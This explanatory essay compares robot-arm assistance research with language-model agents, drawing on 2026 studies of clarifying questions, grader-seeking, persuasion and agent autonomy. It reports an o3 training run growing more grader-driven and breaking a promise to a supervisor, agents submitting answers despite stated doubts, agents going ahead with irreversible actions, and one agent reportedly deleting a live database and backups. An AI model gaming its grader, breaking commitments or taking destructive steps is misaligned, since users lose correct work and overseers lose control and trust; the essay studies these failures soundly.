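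Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that valued the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers have no principled way to choose how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and with several bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

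## Language-model assistants measured against the same assumptions

A coding agent told to "delete the old branch" faces much the same problem as a robot arm after one push on the joystick. In both cases, the user's input fits more than one possible goal. The designers of the arms could arrange conditions that kept this problem manageable, but developers of language-model assistants often can't.

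| Assumption | Robot arm | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tracks its own uncertainty | The program stores a probability for each possible goal | Developers don't program a belief, and models often guess when an instruction is incomplete |
| Evidence about the goal keeps arriving | Every push is evidence, even if the robot never asks | The user writes a few messages, and further evidence usually takes a question |
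| The assistant's payoff is the user's | Designers write a cost for reaching the user's goal | Training rewards whatever a grader scores highly |
| The assistant doesn't change the goal | The user picks an object and usually keeps to it | Conversation can change what the user thinks |
| The user can correct it often | The program reads the joystick 50 times a second | An agent may work for most of an hour, or longer, between inputs |
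| Most mistakes are reversible | The user steers the arm back | A deleted database may be gone for good |

### Guessing instead of asking

A robot arm that uses Bayes' rule starts out with uncertainty about the user's goal because its designers gave it a list of possible goals and a probability for each. Developers don't give a language model such a list, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that they train these models mainly to answer questions rather than to work out when they need to ask one.

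Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how agents perform when they must notice for themselves that something is missing. They took 300 database and software tasks and removed or muddled three to five details in each, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". The agent encounters most of these gaps only as it works. At any time, it can question a simulated person, who supplies the detail if the question concerns one of the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

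| Model | Database tasks, full instructions | Database tasks with gaps | Software tasks, full instructions | Software tasks with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

To pass, an agent has to resolve every gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. This is close to its score of 39%. So even a moderate tendency to guess makes an agent fail most tasks with several gaps.

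The GPT models rarely recognized that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A language model can thus state a doubt that has no effect on what it does next, whereas doubt about the goal automatically changes a hedging arm's motion, because the belief is part of the formula that picks the action.

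Newer models still seldom ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks with complete and incomplete instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs. It paired each model with four harnesses, the software that supplies an agent with context and tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the harnesses and in 26.6% under the fourth. The next table covers the instructions that left something out altogether.

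| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column assumes that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

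An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and sometimes asks a question, but it can finish the job without knowing about a rule, so it breaks the rule without asking. The zero is partly a result of the scoring, since Huang and colleagues held agents to rules that nobody had told them. Still, the agents could have asked whether anything was off limits, and they rarely did. The feeding arm had a similar gap, since it treated the recorded positions of the bites as certain.

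### What a question is worth

In the earlier example with two goals, the robot should ask when the answer is likely to save more time than the question takes. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the same rule for agents in *LHAW* but leave the full calculation to later work. They wrote 285 incomplete versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks and gave each agent a simulated user to consult. Agents asked in 0% to 97% of trials, depending on the model and the type of task. Being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved by up to 32 percentage points, but in a few cases it made no difference.

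Pu and colleagues also changed the description of the user to vary how disruptive a question would be. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting ready to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and kept about two thirds of the benefit. The first description also included an instruction not to guess, and the second an instruction to interrupt only if the model would otherwise get something factually wrong. The drop in questions could reflect weighing the value of information against the burden of asking, but Sonnet may just have been following these instructions.

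A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, hid details of real software bugs from a coding agent, which cut its success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to hurt performance most. Users can often supply those, but are less likely to know about a program's internal state. The researchers then trained a small model to favor questions that were relevant and answerable. With GPT-5 playing the user, the small model's questions helped the agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked only 3.0 per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

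Training seems to improve a model's clarifying questions more than prompting does. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, a measure close to the value of information.

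Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a simpler reward. It added 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and subtracted 0.1 for any other question. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, however little the answer would save. A further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The model got better at asking questions and finishing tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

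In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters was trained to imitate a Bayesian program that keeps a belief and picks the query with the highest expected information gain. The model learned to write out a belief before each query. It went from solving none of a set of hidden-circuit puzzles to solving 93%, and from 32 guesses per secret word to 3.4, but it improved little on a type of puzzle missing from its training. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the database and software tasks had the same question tool and the same kinds of gap, whereas deducing a circuit has little in common with guessing a word or recommending a film.

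Good questions don't prove that a model has a good belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model may choose as a Bayesian would without doing any Bayesian computation internally. This matters because a robot in the off-switch game defers less as its confidence grows, so developers who can't tell how confident an assistant is can't predict when it will stop deferring.

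### A payoff that comes from a grader

In an assistance game, the robot by definition receives the same reward as the human. The feeding arm came close to this because its designers wrote a cost function for reaching the bite the user wanted. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to do what users want behaves exactly like one that tries to get high scores.

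Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' when the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

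The researchers applied this test to OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described conflicts among those other three, the results changed much less from stage to stage. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

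In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
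|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model kept its promise most reliably when it had learned that the grader valued honesty but the company's leaders did not. Its good behavior in that condition is no evidence that it would do what its developers wanted.

The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues tested intermediate stages without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. They found a similar effect in a model that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. It was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model.

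A model like this could be unsure of its objective and still not serve its user. In the off-switch game, the robot does better by waiting for a veto because the veto carries information about the robot's payoff. If that payoff is a grader's score, the user's veto is useful only as far as it predicts the score. Carey's faulty robots pursued the wrong payoff because of a programming error. The o3 results suggest that ordinary training can have a similar effect without such an error.

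### An assistant that can change its user's mind

Hidden-goal MDPs and assistance games both assume that the user's goal stays fixed. Robots can already put this assumption in doubt, as the adaptive arm did when most of its users switched to the bottle it preferred. An assistant that talks has more ways to influence the user's goal. If it is rewarded when the user ends up satisfied, it can earn that reward by serving the user's goal or by talking the user into one that is easier to serve.

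*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can change the views of people who aren't expecting persuasion. The 3,160 participants first spent four weeks using a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

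| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 points |

A lack of opportunity, the explanation Velez and colleagues give, can't fully account for the small covert effect. About 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the covert effect fell entirely on the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A sustained argument evidently has more effect than the covert chatbot's passing mentions, which came at most once per session.

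The comparison also makes open persuasion look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers measured its effect right after the conversation. In a separate test with the same people, a chatbot argued in favor of social media, and about 60% of its effect remained three weeks later.

The open conversation may be the better guide for an assistant that gives advice. Basic income seldom comes up by chance, but a user who asks for help choosing a career has already raised the subject on which the assistant could influence them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, the chatbots in the eight-week experiment had instructions to persuade, and an opinion on public policy is not a goal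 for a task. It is still unclear how much assistants shift their users' goals in ordinary work, when nobody has told them to.

### Longer runs and costlier mistakes

The hedging arm can respond to a push within a fiftieth of a second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it stops. Within three months, the longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, long enough for the arm's program to read the joystick 135,000 times. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the longest runs probably now last hours. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

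Javdani and colleagues' defence of QMDP relies on the user supplying information continuously, so long autonomous runs undermine it. An agent that works alone for 45 minutes may learn nothing more about the user's wishes unless it stops to ask, and a wrong guess five minutes in can misdirect the remaining forty minutes of work. The theory used to justify a robot arm that never asks therefore implies that these agents should ask more.

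Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may be letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Across half a million sessions, users interrupted more often and the agent asked questions more often as tasks grew more complex, with the questions increasing faster.

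Better communication between the user and the assistant could restore some of the joystick's advantages. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) presents a test for voice assistants that let the user follow a long task, ask about it and guide it while a separate agent does the work.

Frequent correction helps less if the damage is permanent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was reportedly working on a company's test system when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The study tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 maintenance tasks, and varied how clearly the instruction identified the action, its target and the damage a mistake could do.

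Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread and be irreversible, so the possible damage hardly affected whether they went ahead. The robot in the off-switch example, by contrast, deferred more readily when a bad action could do more harm. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while high stakes indicate danger without showing what information is missing. Information should still be worth more when the stakes are higher, because the same answer prevents a larger loss.

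Among runs in which an agent acted, 68% were safe when the instruction named its target exactly, compared with 9% when the target was vaguest. The share of runs in which agents asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, and one model asked three times as often under one harness as under another. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had switched off the usual requests for permission, so these figures don't predict how often accidents happen in supervised work.

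However, permission requests may not be much protection. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Most may deserve approval, but if users approve out of habit, their approval is little evidence that the action is good. The off-switch argument holds only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system, which is outside the agent, block destructive commands until a person confirms them. The kitchen game's designers took a similar precaution by barring their assistant from pouring.

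### Whether the robot results carry over

On one view, the robot results should carry over to language-model assistants because the definition of an assistance game doesn't require a physical robot. Any assistant that can't see its principal's goal has to choose between acting, waiting and asking, whether it moves a fork or edits a file. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the game as a general model of a human and an AI assistant, and their limit on what efficient learning can guarantee applies whether or not the assistant has a body.

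Language-model assistants and robots also share designs. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an assistant in which a language model proposes goals from a conversation, drops those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. The assistant then acts on the goals that are likely enough. Fu and colleagues used much the same design for their kitchen arm, with a camera image in place of the conversation. AssistanceZero had already shown that an assistance game can work with far more goals than anyone could list.

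The opposing view is that the robot studies succeeded because the robots were weak and the goals narrow. A robot arm that chooses among three bites of food can't talk its user out of wanting one, and it has no concept of a grader to please. It also moves slowly enough for the user to see a mistake coming. Its designers could write down its belief about the user's goal, the list of possible goals and the payoff. Developers of a language model mostly have to train for behavior that scores well and hope that the model acquires suitable beliefs and aims. A theorem that assumes the assistant and user share a payoff guarantees nothing if training gives the assistant a different one.

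The disagreement is more about whether training can produce what the mathematics assumes than about the mathematics itself. Several groups have trained models to ask better questions, which is fairly encouraging, though the improvement does not always transfer. The evidence on the shared payoff is discouraging, because more reinforcement learning moved the o3 model further from what the theory assumes.

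A language model knows far more than the feeding arm about what people usually want, which should help it think of goals and rules that nobody has mentioned. In AM-Bench, however, that knowledge seldom led agents to ask about missing rules. If weak robots with narrow goals made the problem easier, developers should be more worried by the robots' failures than reassured by their successes. The feeding arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place even though it had only three bites to choose from and a user watching its every move.
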